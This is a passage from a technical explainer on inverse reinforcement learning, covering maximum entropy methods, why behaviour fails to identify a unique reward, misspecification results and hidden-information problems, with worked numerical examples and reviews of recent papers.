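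The performance guarantee holds even when the weight in θ has the wrong sign. A tourist who wants to pass as many bakeries as possible, but holds the map upside down, might average only 0.5 per trip. The fit then gives bakeries a weight of −0.834. A robot that follows the fitted policy also averages 0.5 bakeries per trip, so it does exactly as well as the tourist by the tourist's standards. A robot that *maximizes* the recovered reward takes the first route every day and passes no bakeries.

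The robot that copies can't be guaranteed to do better than the tourist, either. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* explains why. A policy that does at least as well as the tourist under every possible set of weights must do so under both w and −w, and this is possible only if its averages match the tourist's exactly.

When the match is approximate, the possible shortfall grows with the distance between the two lists of averages. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) shows that Abbeel and Ng's method is therefore sensitive to how the modeler scales the features. For example, a mismatch of 0.1 looks small, but if the feature is hours of driving, it equals six minutes, which may matter a lot to a driver.

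A missing feature does more damage to the recovered reward than to the forecast. Suppose the driver takes the three routes with probabilities 0.25, 0 and 0.75. Each bakery he passes adds 1 to his reward, and the level crossing on the middle route subtracts 4. His average reward is 1.5 per trip. The policy fitted to bakeries alone takes the middle route on 26.8% of trips, so its average reward under the driver's values is only 0.43. The forecaster's expected loss is still 0.901 nats.

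### The helicopter controller

Engineers often want to optimize the recovered reward instead of copying the fitted policy along with its noise. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* recommends using the most probable trajectory, or something close to it, once a system is in operation. The tourist example shows that this can go badly, but Ziebart and colleagues report an experiment in which, they argue, it never does worse than the demonstrations.

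They used a simulated helicopter with linear dynamics and random disturbances. They started with the optimal controller for hovering under a known quadratic cost, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. From these flights they recovered one cost function by maximum causal entropy and another by the maximum margin method from the taxi tests. They then computed the optimal controller for each recovered cost function and scored both controllers under the original cost.

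The maximum margin controller did poorly because no cost function makes a trajectory with the features of those flights optimal. The maximum causal entropy controller beat the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues write that, because the cost is quadratic, this controller is "always at least as good as the demonstrated behavior" on the original cost, even though the learner doesn't know that cost.

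The claim is correct for this kind of problem, and the proof takes three steps.

1. The fitted policy matches the average squares and products of the state variables and of the actions. Any quadratic cost is a weighted sum of these, so the policy has the same true cost as the demonstrations.
2. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the fitted policy is a bell curve centered on the best action for the recovered cost. The optimized controller is therefore the fitted policy with its noise removed.
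3. In a linear system, noise in the actions spreads out the later positions without moving their averages. If the true cost rises with squared deviations, removing the noise can only lower it.

The argument holds only if the match is exact, the dynamics are linear, and the true cost penalizes deviations. A pilot who enjoys wobbling, for example, could be worse off with the optimized controller. The recovered cost doesn't have to resemble the true one. If a confused pilot steers away from the hovering point whenever the helicopter drifts, the fit could recover a cost that rewards drifting, and the optimized controller would drift too. It would still do at least as well as the pilot because it would drift more smoothly.

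The experiment also favored the method, because the demonstrations came from an optimal controller with added noise, and removing the noise recovers something close to the optimum. Ziebart and colleagues rigorously show that the learned controller is good, which is probably what a helicopter engineer wants most, but they conclude that they have a rigorous approach to learning a cost function, which is a stronger claim. The tourist's robot does worse than the tourist because routes to work are not an optimal route plus noise.

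### From a cautious forecast to an unbiased explanation

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy as a way to pick "the least committed" probability distribution that satisfies the constraints. Later descriptions often move from predicting behavior to explaining its cause. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (June 2026) concerns very large populations in which each member responds to the average behavior of the rest. Because many rewards can explain the same behavior, the researchers select the matching policy with the most causal entropy, "thereby choosing the least biased explanation of the data", and recover the reward implicitly from the constraints.

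This treats a choice among policies as though it were a choice among rewards. Maximum entropy picks one policy out of the matching set, and several rewards may still produce that policy. More importantly, a forecast can be cautious about actions while the reward behind it is too definite about preferences. A forecaster who knows only that the average is 1.5 has no basis for deciding whether the driver prefers the first route or the middle one, so she gives both a substantial probability. Yet the recovered reward puts the middle route ahead by exactly 0.834, with no margin of error. In the paper's two numerical examples, on the spread of malware and on consumer choice, the recovered policies closely match the expert's. That is good evidence that the forecasts are accurate, but a policy can match closely even if its reward is wrong.

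An earlier paper on the same kind of games, *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025), describes the principle as a "minimally informative prior bias" that resolves the ambiguity between rewards. A modeler who had little prior information about rewards would be left with a wide range of possible rewards. The formulas in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) define a distribution over trajectories, with a single list of weights, although the book describes the method as finding a distribution over reward functions.

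Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does produce a distribution over rewards. Gleave and Toyer explain that it gives some probability to every reward that is compatible with the demonstrations and that the modeler didn't rule out beforehand. In 2022 they noted that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments. It also has to assume some link between reward and behavior, so it can express doubt about the driver's preferences only if that link is right.

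*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that assumption openly. It takes the observed behavior to be optimal or nearly optimal under some unknown reward, and on that basis describes the fit as "encoding demonstrated behavioral preferences as explicit reward scores". A bank doesn't need the assumption if it only wants to predict the next fraudulent payment under its current rules. But to predict how fraudsters would respond to a new security check, it needs the scores to reflect what fraudsters want. It has to rely on the assumption for that, because the entropy argument is not about what fraudsters want.

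## If the agent really is soft-optimal, does its behavior reveal one reward?

The most convenient assumption about an agent is that it knows the true dynamics and is *soft-optimal*, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's soft value. Suppose this is true and the observer has enough records to know the agent's policy exactly. The remaining question is *identification*, or whether only one reward is consistent with that policy.

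For a single choice, behavior nearly reveals one reward. A soft-optimal driver who takes the three bakery routes with probabilities 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616 must value them at 0, 0.834 and 1.668, up to a constant added to all three. When one choice leads to another, a much wider range of rewards fits the same behavior.

### Rewards that cancel

In the stay-or-go game, staying leads to X, and going leads to X or Y with equal probability. The only reward so far has been ln 7, or 1.946, for picking *b* in Y. With that reward, the agent goes with probability 2/3 and, once in Y, picks *b* with probability 7/8.

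We can now add 4 to the reward whenever the agent enters Y and subtract 4 when it leaves, whichever action it takes there. In Y, *a* is then worth −4 and *b* −2.054. The gap is still ln 7, so the agent still picks *b* with probability 7/8. The soft value of Y falls from ln 8 to ln 8 − 4, but the agent gains 4 on arriving, so going to Y still has a soft value of ln 4. All the probabilities are therefore unchanged, and so is the log loss on every possible record.

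This trick is called *potential shaping*, and Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s), the potential, for each state, and change the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor (1 in this game). Here Φ is 4 in Y and zero elsewhere, including at the end. Along any sequence each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

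The game has six pairs of state and action, so a reward on those pairs consists of six numbers, but the policy consists of only three probabilities. That leaves three numbers free, the potentials of the start, X and Y. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, also count one free number per state for economic models in general.

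If the reward can depend on where an action leads, it can vary in a second way without changing the agent's behavior. Suppose going leads to Y half the time. A bonus of 4 for landing in Y then adds 2 to the expected reward of going, the same as a flat bonus of 2 for going. Replacing one with the other is a *redistribution over next states*. It changes the reward for particular outcomes but not the expected reward of any action.

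Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards produce the same maximum causal entropy policy if and only if potential shaping and redistribution turn one into the other. The proof covers endless tasks with discounting and a known degree of randomness in the agent's choices. They also showed that this ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment stays the same, because all the compatible rewards then rank policies in the same order.

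### Strong tastes or steady hands

The degree of randomness is usually unknown too. Suppose the agent chooses with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where a larger α means noisier choices. Multiplying every reward and α by ten leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so an agent who gets a reward of 19.46 for *b* in Y and has an α ten times as large behaves exactly like the original one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore follows the usual practice of setting α to 1 and measuring all rewards in the resulting units.

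This makes it risky to compare weights between people. If the fitted weight per bakery is 0.8 for one driver and 0.4 for another, the first may like bakeries twice as much or may be half as erratic. Ratios of one person's weights do not have this problem. For instance, the Pittsburgh researchers' conversion of turn penalties into seconds would be the same at any α.

### Change the game and the forecasts separate

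If we remove the second choice from the stay-or-go game, the episode ends as soon as the agent arrives in X or Y. Under the original reward, the agent then has nothing to gain either way, so it goes with probability 0.5. Under the reward with the entry bonus, if it lands in Y, it collects 4 and never has to leave. Going is therefore worth 2, and the agent goes with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88. The two rewards predict different behavior in the shortened game, even though no amount of data from the original game could distinguish them.

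Whether they do depends on what changes. The table gives the probability of going under three rewards that fit the original game equally well. "Entry bonus" adds 4 when the agent enters Y and subtracts 4 when it leaves. "Going bonus" adds 2 when the agent goes, wherever it lands, and subtracts 4 when it leaves Y.

| Change to the game | Original reward | Entry bonus | Going bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
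| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| *b* no longer available in Y | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| An extra reward of 1 for going | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Going leads to Y 90% of the time | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| The second step counts half as much | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Half the reward for each action in Y | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| The game ends on arrival | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Potential shaping still leaves behavior unchanged if the coin's probabilities change, because the bonus for entering Y and the penalty for leaving it cancel however often the agent gets there. They no longer cancel if the agent becomes less patient, because the later penalty then counts for less than the earlier bonus. Redistribution no longer preserves behavior if the coin's probabilities change, because it was based on the old ones.

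Skalse and Abate proved general versions of both failures. If the dynamics differ at all between the old environment and the new one, the rewards that fit the old behavior include pairs that are exact opposites in the new environment, or arbitrarily close to it. When two rewards are exact opposites, the best policy under one is the worst under the other. The same result holds for any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state.

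A tiny change can do this because redistribution has no size limit. If the reward adds 100 when going leads to Y and subtracts 100 when it leads to X, the two cancel at even odds. But if the chance of Y rises to 51%, going gains 2, and its probability becomes 0.94 instead of 0.67. With the signs reversed, it becomes 0.22. A modeler who is confident that such bonuses never exceed 5 either way would get a range of only 0.65 to 0.69. So the theorem limits what the data alone can guarantee, but when the change is small, fairly modest outside knowledge can remove most of the danger.

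### Which predictions economists can trust

Economists had a practical reason to study this ambiguity, since they estimate such models mainly to predict the effects of untried policies. The ambiguity doesn't affect a prediction if every reward that fits the observed behavior leads to the same prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues derived exactly when this holds, and the table follows the pattern of their results.

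Removing an option is safe if the dynamics of the remaining ones stay the same. As long as the agent must take some action in Y, it still incurs the penalty for leaving. It is also safe to add to the reward an amount that the modeler can state in advance, such as a subsidy for scrapping an old car. The amount has to be in the units of the reward, so a $2 toll qualifies only if the model already specifies what a dollar is worth to the driver.

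Predictions about percentage changes are generally unsafe, because the size of the change depends on a number that behavior does not reveal. Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. Its choices do not separately reveal its entry cost, its running cost and the scrap value it recovers on leaving, so researchers usually set one of them to zero. If they wrongly set the running cost to zero, operating looks very profitable, and the estimated entry cost and scrap value must be high to explain the firm's behavior. A subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost is then so large that the simulated firm repeatedly enters and leaves to collect it.

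Changing the dynamics is unsafe too, unless the modeler knows enough about the form of the reward. Giving one group of people another group's rewards is also unsafe, except in special cases. Adding a new option is safe only if its reward is a weighted average of the rewards of existing options and its dynamics fit the same pattern.

This matters with real data. Scott modeled how American landowners decide whether to plant crops, and set some of the costs of switching land between uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used farmland resale prices to measure what the land was worth to its owners, and rejected those zeros. The old and new versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but their predicted responses to a rise in replanting costs, which resembles a fertilizer tax, differed even in direction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues could not have found the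 error from behavior alone. They needed the resale prices, which are evidence about value from outside the choices in the model.

Predicting who gains from a policy is harder still. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the data can determine how people would behave after a change without determining how much better or worse off they would be. The exception is again a policy that changes payoffs by a known amount, for which the data determine both.

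### Restricting the reward

The most common remedy is to allow only a few features. If the modeler assumes that the stay-or-go agent cares only about picking *b* in Y, then ln 7 is the only weight that fits, because no weight on that feature has the same effect as a bonus for entering Y. But this uniqueness comes entirely from the assumption. The entry bonus fits the same records perfectly, so the modeler can't tell from them whether excluding it was right.

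Even with a short list of features, behavior may not reveal a single reward. Suppose a model of a cyclist has one weight per meter climbed and another per meter descended. On any ride between two fixed points, the climb minus the descent equals the difference in altitude, whatever the route. A cyclist who loses 0.02 units of reward for each meter climbed and doesn't mind descents will therefore choose routes exactly like one who loses 0.01 for each meter in either direction. (The potential here is altitude.) Observing rides to more destinations won't distinguish the two cyclists if somebody else always picks the destination. But their behavior differs if they can choose between a café on level ground and an equally good one 100 meters up the hill, with the ride ending at whichever they choose. The first cyclist goes up 12% of the time and the second 27%.

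Another approach is to fix the free number in each state directly, by a *normalization*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) studies the rule

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s),

where the modeler supplies both μ, a set of weights on the actions in each state, and g, the average reward under those weights. Exactly one reward satisfies the rule and fits the behavior. To find it, estimate the policy π and treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as a provisional reward. Next, work out the expected total Q(s,a) of that provisional reward for an agent who takes action a and follows μ from then on. The answer is Q(s,a), minus its μ-average in that state, plus g(s).

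In the stay-or-go game, suppose the modeler sets the rewards for staying and for *a* in both X and Y to zero. The procedure then returns the original reward, with ln 7 for *b* in Y and zero for going. If she instead requires the rewards in each state to average zero, *b* in Y is worth 0.973, *a* in Y is worth −0.973, and going is worth 0.486 more than staying. This reward also fits the behavior perfectly, but in the shortened game it gives going a probability of 0.62, while the original reward gives 0.5. Rawat and Rust warn that the choice of a reference action is "far from innocuous" for this reason.

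A normalization is therefore only as reliable as the knowledge used to choose it. Sometimes we have that knowledge. For example, a person who cancels a subscription gets nothing more from it, so zero is a reasonable value for that option. The 2025 paper also suggests using a second dataset, such as medical records that show how patients fared, to set the average reward in each state. That works if the doctor's reward is the outcome in the records, but g will be wrong if the doctor also cares about cost or lawsuits.

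Some purposes require none of this. Rewards that fit the same behavior give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. This holds even for log π(a|s), the trivial reward that fits any behavior. In the stay-or-go game, always going and picking *b* in Y is worth 0.973 more than always staying under the original reward. Under the trivial reward, if both policies pick *a* in X, going is worth −0.819 and staying −1.792, so the difference is again 0.973. Van der Laan and colleagues build on this to put confidence intervals on such differences, and on how much the agent gains or loses if someone restricts its options.

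### Watching the agent somewhere else

The most direct way to learn how an agent behaves in another environment is to watch it in one. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines its reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust also report that Rolland and colleagues showed in 2022 how observations from several environments can guarantee transfer to new ones even when they don't determine the reward completely.

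The reason is that a false reward goes undetected only if its differences from the true reward cancel out in every environment. The going bonus adds 2 for going and subtracts 4 on leaving Y, which cancels out only if going leads to Y half the time. If going leads to Y 90% of the time, the agent goes with probability 0.78 under the original reward and 0.41 under the going bonus, so about a dozen games would usually be enough to tell which reward is right.

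The entry bonus would pass this test, since it cancels out no matter how the coin lands. The 2021 result excludes it by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. The leftover constant is harmless if every episode has the same length, but if the agent can decide when to stop, an extra 1 per step gives it a reason to keep going.

The observer needs many more games when the environments are similar. If going led to Y 51% of the time instead of 90%, the two rewards would give probabilities of 0.670 and 0.661. The observer would need about 11,000 games for that gap to reach twice the standard error.

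### Choosing where to watch

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies which environments a learner should choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. In each round, the learner picks one environment from a finite list, all with known dynamics, and observes the expert there.

Their method measures how informative an environment is by how much the expert's policy would change if each combination of weights changed slightly. If the policy wouldn't change at all, no number of demonstrations there can reveal that combination. The learner first goes through the list of environments in order until it has a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it always picks the environment that would provide the most information about the combinations that are still most uncertain.

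The guarantee needs strong assumptions. The expert must be soft-optimal for the same reward everywhere, with a known degree of randomness, and the reward must be a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Then, with high probability, the learned reward yields a policy whose shortfall in every listed environment is at most of order

d\* d_U / (number of demonstrations),

ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent combinations of weights that the listed environments can reveal between them, and d\* is an effective dimension that also reflects how much the expert's feature totals vary. Apart from the initial phase, the length of the list doesn't matter. For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has an extra term for combinations that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations cannot shrink that term.

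Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then measured its worst shortfall over 1,000 environments it had never seen. In a "uniform" set, all pairs of environments differed about equally, while in a "mixed" set, some pairs were much more alike than others. The figures are in hundredths, and lower is better.

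| Method | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a first phase in turn | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier active method (Buening and colleagues) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Copying actions, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

In the uniform set, most of the improvement came from seeing several environments, and choosing them actively added little. Active choice helped much more in the mixed set. The best-performing version skips the initial phase that the guarantee depends on, which suggests that the theory is too conservative in requiring it.

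The bottom two rows are the most relevant to using rewards for prediction in new situations. In those rows, a reward learned in a single environment transferred *worse* than copying the expert's actions. In another set of tests, where all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well on those environments.

The researchers also used 100 random mazes in which the expert earned rewards for reaching and waiting at one of three goals. Actively choosing mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as visiting them in turn did with 100. The active method often picked mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. In such a maze, the expert wanders evenly through the open space, which shows that it values the ordinary squares equally.

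The experts in these tests were simulated agents that satisfied the soft-optimality assumption exactly, so the results show that the method works when its premise holds. Using it on people would depend more on luck, because researchers can't repeatedly redesign Pittsburgh's roads to learn what its taxi drivers want. They could instead treat bridge closures and new roads as small experiments, provided the drivers know about each change and their preferences stay the same.

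### What the observer may say

An observer with unlimited records of the original stay-or-go game and no other information can infer that the agent prefers *b* to *a* in Y by 1.946, on a scale set by the agent's own randomness. This is a gap in immediate reward only because the game ends there. At the first step, she can infer that going is better than staying by ln 2 when all consequences are counted, but not how much of that comes from the immediate reward for going. She can also infer how any two policies compare in this game and how often the agent would go if *b* were unavailable in Y.

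She can't infer from the agent's behavior in the game whether it is better off in Y or X. Under the original reward, Y has a soft value of 2.08 and X has 0.69, so moving the agent from Y to X before its second choice would make it worse off. With the entry bonus, the agent has already collected its 4 by the time it is in Y, and Y's soft value from then on is −1.92, so the same move would make it better off.

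## If the agent is not soft-optimal, can a good forecast still give a wrong reward?

The maximum entropy forecast has the same expected loss, 0.901 nats per trip, for every driver who averages 1.5 bakeries. That includes the driver who never takes the middle route, so is not soft-optimal with a taste only for bakeries. A score of 0.901 on new trips is some evidence that the average still holds, but no evidence about how the driver chooses.

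### Checks that can expose a wrong model

She can learn more from the same trips by checking *calibration*, which means comparing each forecast probability with how often the event happens. A few weeks without a trip on the middle route would show the mismatch.

Scoring each step of a sequence separately also helps, because agents with the same total loss can differ widely on a single step, as they do in the stay-or-go game.

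A calibrated forecast can miss patterns in the order of trips. A driver on a fixed rota might take the three routes 11.6%, 26.8% and 61.6% of the time, as forecast, even though the rota determines every trip. Comparing the forecast with a model that also uses the previous days' routes would reveal the pattern. If that model has a clearly lower loss on new trips, the original model doesn't describe how the driver chooses.

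These checks can refute the model of the agent but can't confirm it. With enough features, the modeler can match any policy in the recorded environment, even that of an agent who chooses in an entirely different way than the model assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls this problem behavioral misspecification. The reward implied by the model is still well defined, but it may not be the agent's own.

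### How 0.006 nats can hide a large error

Suppose a driver runs one red light in a thousand, and the model gives this a probability of one in a million. The extra loss per light is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) = 0.0059 nats.

That loss, 0.0059 nats, is about what a forecaster expects to lose by estimating one feature average from 85 trips. But a soft-optimal driver's log odds of stopping equal the difference in value between stopping and running the light. The true frequency implies a difference of 6.9 and the model's probability implies 13.8, so the inferred difference is too large by 6.9. If the driver were choosing evenly between two streets, the same loss would shift the inferred difference by only 0.22.

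Adding records helps only slowly. Over 1,000 red lights, there is a 37% chance that the driver runs none of them, in which case the records slightly favor the wrong model.

Even a perfect forecast can give a wrong reward. Suppose the driver values stopping at 13.8 but fails to notice one red light in a thousand, and so runs it. An observer who assumes soft-optimality fits the frequency of 0.001 exactly but concludes that stopping is worth only 6.9, because the observer mistakes the driver's inattention for a weaker preference for stopping.

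The mistake becomes serious in an emergency. If getting a passenger to the hospital sooner is worth 10 units to the driver, the recovered reward implies that he should run the light, and the model predicts that he will 96% of the time. By his own values he should wait, and he runs the light only 2% of the time when he notices it. No number of ordinary driving records would reveal this mistake.

### Which mistakes leave the ranking intact

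Real people are not exactly soft-optimal. In their 2024 paper on identification, Skalse and Abate point out that human data differ observably from data simulated with the standard models.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies an observer who is wrong about the rule an agent uses to turn its true reward into behavior. She watches until she knows the agent's policy exactly, then finds a reward that would produce that policy under the rule she assumes. Theorem 3.4 covers an observer who assumes the maximum causal entropy model. If her only mistake is about how random the agent's choices are, her reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly. For any other mistake about the agent's rule, at least one true reward would lead her to a wrong ranking.

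She gets no warning, because every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. (The framework leaves out agents who never take certain actions, since the model can't fit them exactly.)

The inferred reward can be wrong even if the agent's rule is similar to the soft-optimal one. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent also chooses with exponential probabilities, but it values each action as if it will choose perfectly from then on, while a soft-optimal agent allows for its own later randomness. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent plays the stay-or-go game, with a reward of ln 7 (about 1.946) for picking *b* in Y and a penalty of 1 for going. Going leads to Y half the time, and the agent assumes it will then pick *b*, so it values going at −1 + 0.973 = −0.027. Staying is worth 0, so the agent goes with probability 0.493.

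The observer recovers the reward for *b* correctly. But under her model, the chance of reaching Y adds only 0.693 to the value of going, so she estimates the penalty for going as 0.72. Under the reward she infers, always going and picking *b* is worth 0.25, and she concludes that going is best.

Skalse and Abate find that maximum causal entropy tolerates more mistakes about the agent than assuming perfect optimality does, but fewer than assuming Boltzmann rationality. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will find the best policies whenever the agent tries every action and chooses the best ones most often. That guarantee does not hold for an observer who assumes perfect optimality.

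They also proved that with nearly any model, getting the discount factor or the dynamics wrong removes the guarantee of finding the best policies. At the time, they presumed that small errors in either would do little harm.

### Measuring the size of the error

In the stay-or-go example, the agent loses only 0.027 units by following the wrong recommendation, but under the theorem this is a failure like any other. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures how wrong a reward can be. To compare two rewards, Skalse and Abate remove the parts of each that cannot affect the ranking of policies and rescale what is left to length 1. Half the distance between the two results is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if the rewards are exact opposites.

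By this measure, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible if the discount factor or the dynamics are even slightly wrong. The paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle would give 0.71.

The stay-or-go game shows how a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a wrong reward despite a good forecast. Suppose the agent counts the second step at 99% of the first, and its reward is 990 for landing in Y and −1,000 for leaving. For this agent the two amounts cancel, so it goes with probability 0.665, almost the same as the original 0.667. An observer who counts both steps equally would recover roughly the original reward and conclude that going is best. But when both steps count equally, each landing in Y gives the agent a net reward of −10, a loss far larger than *b* is worth.

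This counterexample requires rewards about 500 times larger than any the agent's choices suggest. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restricted set includes the true reward.

They also proved that small errors in the observed policy can produce the largest possible error in the reward. For example, an agent who prefers *a* to *b* by 0.01 chooses *a* 50.25% of the time. If an observer estimates 49.75%, she gets the preference backwards, and the distance is 1. Limiting the overall size of the reward doesn't help, because most of it might consist of bonuses and penalties that cancel.

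This example matters even though the agent seems to barely care, because we can't infer the scale of the reward from behavior. A person who chooses almost at random might care a great deal but find the options hard to tell apart, as patients choosing between two unfamiliar treatments easily could. For the maximum causal entropy model in a finite environment, ruling out both near-indifference and near-certainty would restore a guarantee when errors in the policy are small enough.

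### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, but began with a negative result of their own. For any task with continuous actions and any set of records, they constructed a person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration, so it can be arbitrarily large if the range of rewards is unbounded.

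Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favors low or high numbers depending on an unknown parameter. The person follows the model except when the parameter is almost 0, when they are also strongly drawn to a tiny interval around 1. The only recorded choice happens to be 1, so the observer infers a parameter near 1 when the true value is near 0. Hong and colleagues consider this kind of bias unlikely in practice, since it has to favor exactly the recorded actions.

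Their positive result limits the damage from more ordinary biases. With unlimited records, the main argument is short. Let θ\* be the true weights, and let D be the extra log loss that the assumed model would have if the observer gave it those weights. No weights can bring the loss below the agent's own entropy, so the fitted weights θ̃ improve on θ\* by at most D. If the loss curve bends upward with curvature at least c, weights that are far apart must differ noticeably in loss, and therefore

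‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ 2D/c.

The published theorem shows that the squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the agent, provided that both the model and the agent's actual behavior have enough curvature, a condition called *strong log-concavity*. This condition can fail in simple tasks, such as a small grid given by Hong and colleagues in which moving up is the best choice when the unknown reward is low or high, but not in between.

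The usefulness of the bound depends on c. In the example with three routes to work, the curvature is the variance of the number of bakeries under the forecast, which is 0.48 at the fitted weight of 0.834. If D is 0.0059 nats, the weight per bakery can be wrong by at most about 0.17. For the inattentive driver at the red light, D is also about 0.0059, but the curvature is only 0.000001. The bound allows an error of 109 units, although the actual error is 6.9.

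Hong and colleagues tested how the reward error changes with the model error in three small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In the grids, the unknown was the reward for reaching a goal, and the simulated agents either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In the game, the unknown was the pad's position, and the simulated players misjudged their thrusters or had not finished training. Errors in the reward tended to be smaller when differences in behavior were smaller.

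They also recorded ten people playing a version of the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to copy the pooled recordings, then shifted the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play toward that policy. The reward error fell as the model improved.

These results are encouraging, but each experiment estimated a single number. The human experiment also moved the model straight toward the policy that generated the data, so the error had to vanish once the model matched that policy. In practice, researchers don't know that policy, and correcting a model for one bias might make the effect of another worse.

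Skalse and Abate object to measuring errors by the distance between weights. Doubling every reward changes the weights a lot but leaves the ranking of policies the same, while flipping the signs of weights that are all very small barely changes them but reverses the ranking. They also criticize the assumption that the records single out one reward, which usually fails even when the agent is soft-optimal. These are fair objections to using the bound as a general guarantee, but they matter less when the modeler has a short list of trusted features and wants to know roughly how much each one matters.

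### Hidden causes

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans attributed this problem to a general feature of wrong models. Optimizing for prediction improves a model's fit to what can be observed, but values and beliefs are hidden. If the model is wrong, the optimization may set them to whatever best compensates for the model's errors.

In their procrastination example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. An observer who assumes that she plans well, apart from some random noise, becomes very confident after six days of waiting that she doesn't care about the task. When she does it, this observer attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and the estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it started. An observer who allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give immediate costs too much weight, never becomes confident that Alice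 doesn't care.

A wrong account can also predict better than a nearly right one. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will be right 99% of the time. Log loss penalizes its error on the last day more heavily, but perhaps not enough. If this model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, its total log loss is 5.6 nats. A model that includes the goal but gives the person's actual action a probability of only 0.94 each day has a total loss of 6.2 nats.

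One reply is that understanding someone's goal should improve many small predictions along the way. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but point to the history of language modeling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet models that treated text as a simple sequence of words had predicted it better than models that used those trees.

### Information missing from the record

Sometimes an agent chooses well for reasons the observer can't see. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, treatment B is better for the rest, and the doctors always choose correctly. If the records omit blood pressure, an observer using the standard method will conclude that B is better and that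 the doctors make a mistake one time in four.

The 75% forecast for B is perfectly calibrated, and no richer model of the same records can improve on it. But the recovered reward is higher for B than for A by ln 3, or about 1.10, for every patient. A hospital that maximized this reward would give everyone B, which is the wrong treatment for every patient with low blood pressure.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much information might be missing from the records. They first fit a reward in the usual way and freeze it. Then, for each recorded trajectory, they look for the smallest adjustments to the reward that would make the actions look nearly optimal. Larger adjustments suggest that the records omit more of what mattered. The table shows results for a cancer simulator and for real treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care.

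| Setting | What the observer sees | Accuracy of standard fit | Accuracy with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
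| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments shrink when the observer sees additional useful information and hardly change when the additional information is useless, as they should. The gain in accuracy is less informative, because the method fits the adjustments to the same actions they are meant to explain.

In three simulated navigation tasks, the standard fit was almost perfect except in the few places where the hidden information mattered, where its accuracy was between 59% and 68%. Averaging accuracy over whole trips could easily hide such a failure.

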